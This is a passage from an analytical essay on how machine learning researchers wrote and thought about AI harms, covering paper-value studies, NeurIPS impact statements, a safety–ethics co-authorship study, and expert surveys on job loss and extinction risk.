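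Either paper would have had data, a score and a baseline, but neither could have shown how many people would lose their jobs. That number also depends on prices, wages and demand, which economists know how to study and most machine learning reviewers do not. The work therefore appeared elsewhere. The journal version of the 47% forecast, Frey and Osborne (2016), appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The OECD's employment directorate commissioned the reply by Arntz and colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock published their occupation scores with the American Economic Association, in a session whose discussants included the economists Jason Furman and Hal Varian. They thanked Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, among others, for comments on drafts.

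Job loss also differs from unfairness and unreliability in that it can happen when a system works as intended. Engineers can reduce the harm from a face recognition system that fails on dark-skinned women by improving it, but improving a translation system may make translators easier to replace. Computer scientists could still have tried to build systems that help workers instead of replacing them. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell described one such design, the "learning apprentice", which assists a person and learns from that person's decisions. They added that an apprentice trained by a team might eventually outperform every member.

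## Counts of papers and impact statements

In the papers on fairness, robustness and accidents, researchers chose to write about things going wrong. Most machine learning papers are about other topics, and several groups have read or counted large numbers of papers to find out how often researchers mentioned harm in them.

### A hundred influential papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. A sentence about beating earlier methods, for example, counted towards "performance". They began with seven ethical principles and user rights, so that they would notice if these were missing, and added other values as they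 found them. They also rated how well each paper connected its work to a societal need and how fully it discussed possible negative effects.

| What the paper mentioned or valued | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any need of society | 32% |
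| Any possible negative effect | 2% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Two papers mentioned negative effects, but only one discussed them. None of the sampled papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces or generating video mentioned surveillance or faked videos.

Two people independently annotated 40 of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on the needs of society (0.60) and negative effects (0.79), so the 2% figure is one of the more reliable results.

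The 98% figure is also easy to misread, because a paper could be entirely about unreliable systems and still count as mentioning no negative effects. Several papers in the sample were about adversarial examples. Birhane and colleagues recorded a sentence about how these raise "concerns about the robustness of current classifiers" under robustness and under identifying limitations. Researchers rarely wrote about what their own work might do to other people.

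Birhane and colleagues also chose highly cited papers instead of a random sample, because such papers show newcomers what the field rewards. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but researchers mostly cite a paper because they use its method, so a critique of somebody else's face recognition software was unlikely to be included. Two of the four years sampled were before deep learning became dominant, when far fewer products used machine learning.

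Birhane and colleagues also argued that the most common values concentrate power. Performance usually meant the average number of correct answers, with every case weighted equally, which can hide bad results for a small group. Efficiency usually meant being able to train larger models, and only 15% of the papers that valued it also valued needing few resources. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. That rise is a count, but the argument about power depends on how one interprets the papers' wording, since a faster algorithm helps a student with one computer as well as helping Google train a bigger model.

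A larger sample would have been useful, but the simple programs that Birhane and colleagues trained to find the values automatically did poorly on most of them. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) reports a later attempt at automatic detection using only abstracts, where researchers have the least room to mention harm.

### The 2020 NeurIPS rule

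NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required each paper submitted to that year's conference to include a statement of its broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to cover both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

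Under a separate rule, the organisers could reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. The call's examples were work that reinforces "unfair bias" and work whose main purpose is harm or injury. Michael Littman told VentureBeat (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, 2020) that reviewers with expertise in ethics would assess any paper the initial reviewers had flagged. He added that the norms for the new statements were "not yet well established".

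The conference received more than 9,400 submissions. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 of them reached the ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

Few people denied that AI caused social problems, but they disagreed about whether researchers should have to write about them in their own papers. Supporters of the rule requiring impact statements argued that researchers know the weaknesses of a new method before anyone else, so they can warn lawmakers early and perhaps change their own plans. Critics answered that most researchers have no training in predicting social effects. Prunkl and colleagues, who wanted the rule to work, took this objection seriously and compared the rule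 to asking ethicists to write about whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. The statement also came late, because researchers submit a paper after finishing the research.

A British funding body had once made a similar request of nanoscience researchers, asking them to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, very few mentioned the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

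The rule interested researchers concerned with fairness and researchers concerned with human extinction. Five of the six people who wrote the Prunkl paper worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. Carolyn Ashurst, one of the five, ran a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, with Rosie Campbell, Deborah Raji, Solon Barocas and Stuart Russell. Barocas had co-founded the first fairness workshop in 2014.

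In a small survey, Abuhamad and Rheault's *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), the vast majority of those who had submitted a paper had spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and nearly half had spent less than one hour. More than 75% believed that reviewers ignored the statements completely, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them.

### What the statements said

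Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were 138 words or shorter. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25% in theory, 24% in optimisation and 2% in applications. Most theory papers did not opt out, although theorists were allowed to.

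To find out which harms came up, Ashurst and colleagues counted words. Nanayakkara and colleagues had earlier read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme, with the results that Ashurst and colleagues quote. The table combines the two, and a dash means that there is no figure:

| Concern | Occurrences of related words, 1,898 statements | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 884 | 24% |
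| Robustness and reliability | 865 | 21% |
| Privacy | 403 | 19% |
| Safety | 202 | – |
| Environment | – | 10% |
| Interpretability | – | 10% |
| Labour | – | 6% |

The percentages are more reliable than the word counts, because one long statement can use "privacy" twenty times and some of the counted words have other meanings. "Bias" is also a technical term in statistics, and the robustness total includes 296 uses of "adversarial", which is also part of "generative adversarial network", a popular technique for generating images. Still, the order of the three leading concerns is the same with both methods, with fairness slightly ahead of robustness.

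Neither study gives a figure for extinction or loss of control. Ashurst and colleagues' list of the 30 most common words about society contains no word for either, but the rarest word on the list occurred 202 times, so a subject could come up in dozens of statements without making the list. A researcher worried about misaligned objectives might also have used only the general word "safety". One can conclude only that extinction was not a common theme.

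Even a true count of zero would be weak evidence of what people believed, because each statement was supposed to cover the impact of one paper. Someone who thinks AI may one day end humanity can also believe that a slightly faster image classifier makes no difference to that risk. The same applies to jobs. Labour came up in only 6% of the sample, about 18 statements, although the AI experts in Walsh's 2017 survey had thought that 44% of the occupations he asked about were at risk. Unemployment results from many systems and many employers' decisions, and rarely from a single paper. Bias and privacy problems are easier to connect to a particular dataset or model. Language researchers mentioned unemployment even less often. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), a corpus of ethics statements from their papers, contains only 10 that mention it.

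It is harder to count the statements that named no harm. Statements averaged 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 20% contained no synonym of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. A statement that mentions only surveillance, for example, names a harm without using a synonym of "negative". Nanayakkara and colleagues did find statements that left out negative effects or denied having any.

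All these figures are for accepted papers. Nearly 80% of submissions were not accepted, and their statements are not in the dataset.

### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate impact statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the new programme chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. Authors now had to answer a list of questions, most of them about things like whether they had shared their code, and one about whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could answer no, and the chairs told reviewers to reward honest answers.

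Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but researchers could use the extra page for another experiment instead. The change also made these discussions harder to study, because there is no longer one labelled section to collect from every paper.

The chairs' examples of negative effects were disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, unfairness, and threats to privacy and security. They did not include unemployment or loss of control, and an author in a hurry will probably choose from the list. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces a later version of the question, whose examples still include neither. But the later guidance also covers harms from technology that is "being used as intended and functioning correctly",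 which describes job loss well.

Ethics review continued, and in 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds. By 2022, the idea of writing about the consequences of research had spread to the computer vision conference CVPR, which "strongly encourages" authors to discuss them, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022).

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. They based this on papers' author lists, which show whom researchers worked with rather than what they mentioned in the text. The figure depends on how they sorted the papers and the people.

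Roytburg and Miller drew 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, then searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also 41% of the papers that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that contained a keyword, which left 6,442. At the four general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), 2,825 of 48,122 papers remained, or about 6%.

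Each remaining paper's score was the share of its keywords that were safety keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. About 45% of the papers had only safety keywords, 46% had only ethics keywords, and the rest were mixed. Each author was scored the same way, based on all their papers.

The keywords reduce the four framings to two, safety and ethics. The safety list includes existential risk and reward hacking, but also robustness, explainability and "testing". The ethics list combines racial bias with job automation, privacy and deepfakes. Under these keywords, a paper about a car that cannot detect objects in fog counts as safety, and so does a paper about explaining a refused loan to the applicant. The 83% figure therefore does not specifically measure how isolated the researchers who worried about extinction were.

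Roytburg and Miller also give the figure for each group separately. Of the collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and for ethics it is 68.2%. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but this is because each collaboration across the divide counts against both groups and only once in the total. Suppose there are 1,000 collaborations:

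| Type of collaboration | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety with safety | 469 |
| Ethics with ethics | 362 |
| Safety with ethics | 169 |

Then 831 of the 1,000 collaborations stay within a group. These are 469 (73.5%) of the 638 that involve safety and 362 (68.2%) of the 531 that involve ethics. The separation is considerable, since about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within a group if the same people had chosen their co-authors at random.

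Some of this divide comes from the method, however. Co-authors' labels are not independent, because a joint paper counts towards both people's scores. Someone who has written only pure safety papers and someone who has written only pure ethics papers can never appear as co-authors, since any joint paper would change at least one of their records. The 17% of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve people who have used both vocabularies, as about half of the authors with two or more papers had. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the effect of the joint papers, so it cannot show how large that effect is. It would be better to label each pair of co-authors by the papers they did not write together.

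The paper's second main result is about the people who connect the two groups. Two researchers may be linked by a chain in which each person has written with the next. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics to 5% of the papers, but the detailed results give this figure for people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the groups. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in this field have very many co-authors, and it has little to do with safety and ethics.

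The chain lengths are also ambiguous. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so by this measure they are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Other reviewers have looked for problems that the two groups share. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found much safety research on practical faults in existing systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a March 2026 map of the literature, also looks for common ground. These reviews do not contradict the network study, because two people can work on the same problem, such as making a model's decisions understandable, and never write a paper together. Whether reviewers find shared problems also depends on what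 they count as safety, since a reviewer who includes robustness will find far more practical work than one who includes only research on loss of control.

### Research outside the counts

None of these counts covers the whole period from 2015 to 2022. Birhane and colleagues' sample includes only two of those years, the impact statements come from one, and Roytburg and Miller's count starts in 2020. All three omit 2016, when ProPublica published its report on COMPAS and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

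Roytburg and Miller's twelve conferences do not include KDD, so their count would miss the data miners' early papers on discrimination even if it went back that far. It also leaves out Frey and Osborne's forecast, which appeared in a journal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is excluded because it was released as a preprint, although Roytburg and Miller used its five problems to choose surveys for their safety keywords. They left out preprints partly to avoid counting papers twice and partly because preprints have not been reviewed. Excluding preprints probably affects the count for safety more than the count for fairness, which had its own conference by 2018.

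The largest gap in these counts is the absence of rejected papers. If reviewers were harder on papers about loss of control than on papers about bias, few papers about loss of control would appear in the proceedings, even if many researchers were interested in the subject. The 2020 submissions could have helped to settle the question, because all of the more than 9,400 papers needed an impact statement, but the public dataset contains only accepted papers.

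## Surveys of machine learning conference authors

Surveys can record opinions that researchers never published in conference proceedings. Three large surveys of NeurIPS and ICML authors took place before ChatGPT, and the organisers repeated several questions, so it is possible to follow opinion over time.

| Survey | Dates | Authors contacted | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
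| 2019 | September–October 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of advanced AI, ran the 2016 survey with three colleagues. The main results are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the full answers are in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Two of those colleagues, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, ran the 2019 survey with a different team. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers to its policy questions, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports its predictions. The forecasting paper gives a response rate of 20%, apparently because it doesn't count invitations to people recontacted from the 2016 survey.

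AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the original survey with almost all the same questions. It closed on 3 August 2022, nearly four months before the release of ChatGPT. To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of questions, so many results come from only 150 to 300 people.

### The chance of an "extremely bad" outcome

All three surveys included a question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016 and 2022, HLMI meant unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist one day and then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

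| Long-run effect | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean rose from 9% to 14%. This is possible because the median depends only on the middle answer. Suppose that each survey had reached five people:

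| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dora | Emil | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 28% | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 43% | 5% | 14% |

Dora and Emil have become much more worried, and Chen, in the middle, has not changed. The real surveys mostly reached different people each time, so part of the rise could come from differences in who replied.

Respondents differed widely around the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 25% of them put the chance at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more. The median for an extremely good outcome changed more than the median for an extremely bad one, falling by half.

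The 2% in 2019 is not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues had redefined the machine as one that only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents may well have thought a machine that still needs people for some tasks was less dangerous.

"Extremely bad" is also vague, and a respondent might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship. In 2022 AI Impacts therefore asked some respondents directly about AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5%, so most people had probably understood the original question as intended. Neither question gave a deadline, so someone who expected HLMI in 20 years and someone who expected it in 300 could both answer 5%, though only the first had much reason to consider the risk in their own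 work.

### Support for safety research

In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from a little under half in 2016. Sources differ on the 2016 figure. The table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* has 35% answering "more" and 12% "much more", a total of 47%, which Zhang and colleagues used. The paper's text gives 48%, and AI Impacts later gave 49%, with 14% answering "much more". Only 167 people had answered the question, so two percentage points are three or four people, and small differences in data cleaning could explain the gap. The rise to 69% is much too large to be explained by data cleaning, and with samples of 167 and 263, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 10 points.

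It is less clear what these people were supporting. AI Impacts defined safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and gave four examples:

- making algorithms easier for people to interpret
- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification of AI systems
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

An engineer who dismissed the risk of extinction could support more AI safety research because it included verification, and an economist could support it because it included policy research. The answers therefore show broad support for making AI less risky, but not for any one framing.

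Zhang and colleagues redefined safety research in 2019 as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions, and dropped the example about existential risk. They found that 68% of respondents wanted this research to have higher priority. AI Impacts went back to the old definition in 2022 and got almost the same result, so the new wording cannot account for the whole increase since 2016.

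### Russell's problem

The 2016 and 2022 surveys also contained an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about misaligned objectives, followed by three questions about it.

| Opinion of the problem | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% |
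| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% |

By 2022 most researchers accepted that Russell had found a real problem, but 40% thought their colleagues' time was better spent on something else, and only 27% thought it was better spent on this problem. Someone can believe that a problem matters and still think, as Andrew Ng did, that nobody can work on it productively yet. They may also think the problem is so hard that a year spent on robustness would achieve more. The organisers did not ask for reasons, so the surveys don't show which of these views respondents held. Respondents who called the problem important did not necessarily fear extinction. The excerpt ends with King Midas and the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which a designer of social media feeds could agree with.

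Respondents took the danger from AI somewhat seriously, but many thought that other people's concerns were misinformed. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59% of those asked in 2022 thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research. In 2016, 74 respondents had described the misunderstandings they had in mind. The most common answer, given by 13, was that the public underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Eleven mentioned the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and only two said that people underestimated systemic social risks.

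### Thirteen issues in 2019

The 2019 survey is the only one of the three that put fairness, reliability, jobs and the alignment of AI with human values on a single scale. Zhang and colleagues gave each researcher five issues chosen at random from a list of 13. The researchers rated how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage each issue over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). A 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults had included similar questions.

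| Issue | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Accuracy of medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| Cyberattacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
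| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Unemployment | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| US–China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The exact order of the top scores means little because the margins of error are about 0.1 either way. The low scores for value alignment, unemployment, hiring bias and competition with China are more reliable. Researchers did not treat fairness as a single concern, since they ranked unfairness in criminal justice first and hiring bias near the bottom. Criminal justice may have come first because the dispute over COMPAS had been running for three years by then.

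Researchers rated only the top three issues higher than the public did. They were clearly less worried than the public about value alignment. However, that item was about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which hardly anyone would associate with extinction, and none of the other items mentioned extinction either. The ten-year limit would also have discouraged high ratings from people who took the danger seriously but expected it later.

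The unemployment item has a different problem, because it asked respondents to rate the importance of a policy, guaranteeing "a good standard of living for those who lose their jobs to automation". A researcher who expected mass unemployment but disliked welfare spending would have given it a low score. This may partly explain why job loss seemed so much less important here than in the discussions at NIPS in 2015.

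Average responses also differed by region. On surveillance, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Europe averaged 2.81 and those with degrees from China averaged 2.10, although only 27 researchers were in the latter group.

The survey showed that opposition to autonomous weapons extended beyond the people who signed the open letter of 2015. Of the researchers asked, 58% strongly opposed others in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation started such work, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actions. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Even before NeurIPS introduced impact statements, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of potentially harmful work before publishing it.

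### How the wording changed the answers

In 2016 the organisers asked about the arrival of human-level machines in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI directly. Others first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

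The median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for full automation. These answers contradict each other, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do all of their jobs. Respondents also put the automation of AI researchers 50 years away, ten years after HLMI, although HLMI would already be able to do that job. Another group estimated the chance of each event within 20 years, and their medians were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

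Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote that they did not know why the two questions produced such different forecasts. Going through occupations one by one may remind people of everything a surgeon does. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would replace people, although they were asked to consider only what was feasible. The HLMI question also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The surveys do not establish when researchers expected machines to take everyone's job, because the forecasts fell either within a young researcher's working life or long after their retirement, depending on the question.

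The phrasing of the HLMI question had a smaller effect. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said in 40 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%.

The questions about extinction produced another contradiction. In 2022 the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. Other respondents gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might be random, since different people had answered the two questions, or that a specific story might make an outcome easier to believe.

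With only 149 and 162 respondents, chance was a reasonable explanation for the gap between the two medians. It became a poor one in 2023, when AI Impacts asked 1,321 and 661 people the same questions and again got medians of 5% and 10%. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a gap that random sampling would rarely produce in samples of this size. The effect particularly favours the extinction framing, because respondents give higher estimates when a question describes how the disaster would happen.

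Much larger effects are possible. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique of a newer survey, describes the same institute's 2023 experiment with estimates of extinction risk. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The participants were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues concede that something similar might affect AI researchers to some extent. They doubt that the effect would be as extreme, because researchers are used to numbers and because respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates. However, those respondents may have thought more about the risk because it already worried them.

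Any single figure from these surveys is therefore not very reliable. Comparisons between years are safer when the wording stays the same, because the same distortion probably affects both years, so the rise in support for safety research is better evidence than the 5% figure.

### Who replied, and who was asking

In each survey, about four out of five authors did not reply. In 2016 and 2019 the organisers looked up a sample of non-respondents online and compared them with the respondents. In 2016, respondents had an average of 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. In 2019, 33% of respondents were doctoral students, compared with 20% of non-respondents. The respondents were therefore somewhat junior. This probably matters little for the estimates of extinction risk, since Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that seniority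 had hardly any effect on them.

A more serious worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer questions about it, which comparing citations cannot detect. Suppose that 24 of 100 invited authors think an extremely bad outcome has at least a 10% chance. If 8 of those 24 and 9 of the other 76 reply, the response rate is 17%, as in 2022, and 47% of respondents are worried. That is close to the survey's 48% but about twice the true share. In this example, worried authors are almost three times as likely to reply as the others, which seems a lot for people who didn't know what the survey was about. The 2016 invitation did not mention its content or goals. Even if the true share were 24%, it would be far more than the "loud minority" that sceptics suspected.

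The organisers had views of their own. In her commentary on the 2016 results, Grace called human extinction the change in the world "that matters most". The Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had supported the survey, and Bostrom is thanked in the acknowledgements for inspiring it. None of this would alter anyone's answers, but it could influence which questions were asked and which results were emphasised. AI Impacts announced "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments", partly because a third of respondents thought Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems, although nearly two-thirds thought it less valuable.

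In October 2025 Grace answered critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was, and accepted that the terse write-up of the 2022 survey might have contributed to them. Grace and colleagues had already defended the response rate by pointing out that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get replies from about 10%. They had also changed the method in 2023 by offering everyone $50, after a trial in which paid invitations got noticeably more replies. The payment gives people with no interest in AI risk a reason to take part.

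### Results since ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023 and invited authors from six venues instead of two. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, but the mean had fallen back to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% had dropped from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed. ChatGPT had made the subject famous, but it evidently did not make the average researcher more afraid of extinction. More safety research had the support of 70% of respondents. The survey showed half of the respondents an additional example of safety research, about reducing bias, but this did not significantly change their answers.

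Expectations about timing changed much more:

| Survey | Year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Year for a 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates come from averaging the probabilities given by all respondents, including those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The 2016 dates are therefore later than 2056 and 2106, the years implied by the medians of 40 and 90 years. The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, despite AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and other advances, and then by 13 years in little more than a year.

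In 2023 researchers also rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next came manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups building powerful tools (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%), and economic inequality (71%). In the first four, people use AI to do harm and the system may work perfectly, so these problems fit poorly into the four framings of the earlier period.

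AI Impacts has since run another survey, in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon".

### The 2016 forecasts in 2026

Respondents in 2016 also predicted when AI would manage 32 specific tasks. One was "routinely and autonomously" coming up with and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of this in 50 years, or by 2066. Respondents put even the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose problems have known answers, 35 years away. In 2023 the forecast for journal theorems was down to 22 years. Grace and colleagues had also added a harder task, solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which respondents placed 27 years away.

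Live Science reported in September 2026, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematicians had posed both problems, so these proofs do not meet the 2016 question's requirement that AI come up with the theorems itself. But AI can now prove results good enough for any top journal, 40 years ahead of the median forecast.

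The same respondents had given the theorem task a 10% chance by 2026, so a single early success does not refute their forecast. Only 31 people answered that question, about half of them in this form. Other forecasts from 2016 were more accurate or erred in the opposite direction. The median forecast for writing a good high-school history essay was seven years, and ChatGPT arrived after six and a half. Respondents expected folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee to take five and a half years, but in 2023 researchers still thought it was in the future.

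Researchers tended to be too optimistic about robots and far too pessimistic about mathematics, which is much closer to their own work. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics. These forecasting errors weaken the argument, common among sceptics before 2022, that researchers could safely leave the problem for later because very capable AI was many decades away. They do not show whether 5% is too high or too low a probability for an extremely bad outcome.

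## Polls of data miners, senior AI researchers and language researchers

The surveys of NeurIPS and ICML authors missed most data miners and language researchers, and the people who replied were somewhat junior. Other polls reached both groups, as well as senior researchers, but their samples were smaller or less carefully chosen.

### KDnuggets' polls of data miners

In May 2015, KDnuggets polled its readers on when software would take over most of the expert-level tasks that data scientists were doing. According to KDnuggets' *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?*, 51% of the 255 voters expected this within ten years, including 5% who thought it had already happened. Another 19% answered "never".

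Readers immediately argued about what "expert-level" meant. Katharina Morik commented that experts always work just above the level of what software can already do. By that definition, "never" is almost the only possible answer, so some of the 19% may have chosen it because of how they understood the term rather than because they doubted the software. Gregory Piatetsky, who founded the site and co-wrote the 1996 survey of data mining, replied that he meant the work that data scientists with a PhD, or equivalent skills, were doing at the time.

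In early 2020 the site asked the same question again. KDnuggets' *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020) reports that 58% of 636 voters expected the change within ten years, and that the median answer was eight or nine years. The median in 2015 had been about ten years, so the expected date had moved from 2025 to 2028 or 2029. AutoML is software that builds machine learning models automatically. Voters who had done at least two AutoML projects were more likely than those who had done none to say that the change had already happened (12% against 7%), but also more likely to say that it never would (20% against 16%).

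The 2015 headline mentioned unemployment, but the question was only about tasks. In 2021 about 70% of readers told KDnuggets that demand for data scientists would grow over the next ten years, and over 90% expected the role to change. If similar people voted in 2020 and 2021, many must have expected both that software would do much of their current work and that employers would want more data scientists. These readers showed little fear for their own jobs, though the organisers of the 2018 KDD panel had treated such fear as something to alleviate.

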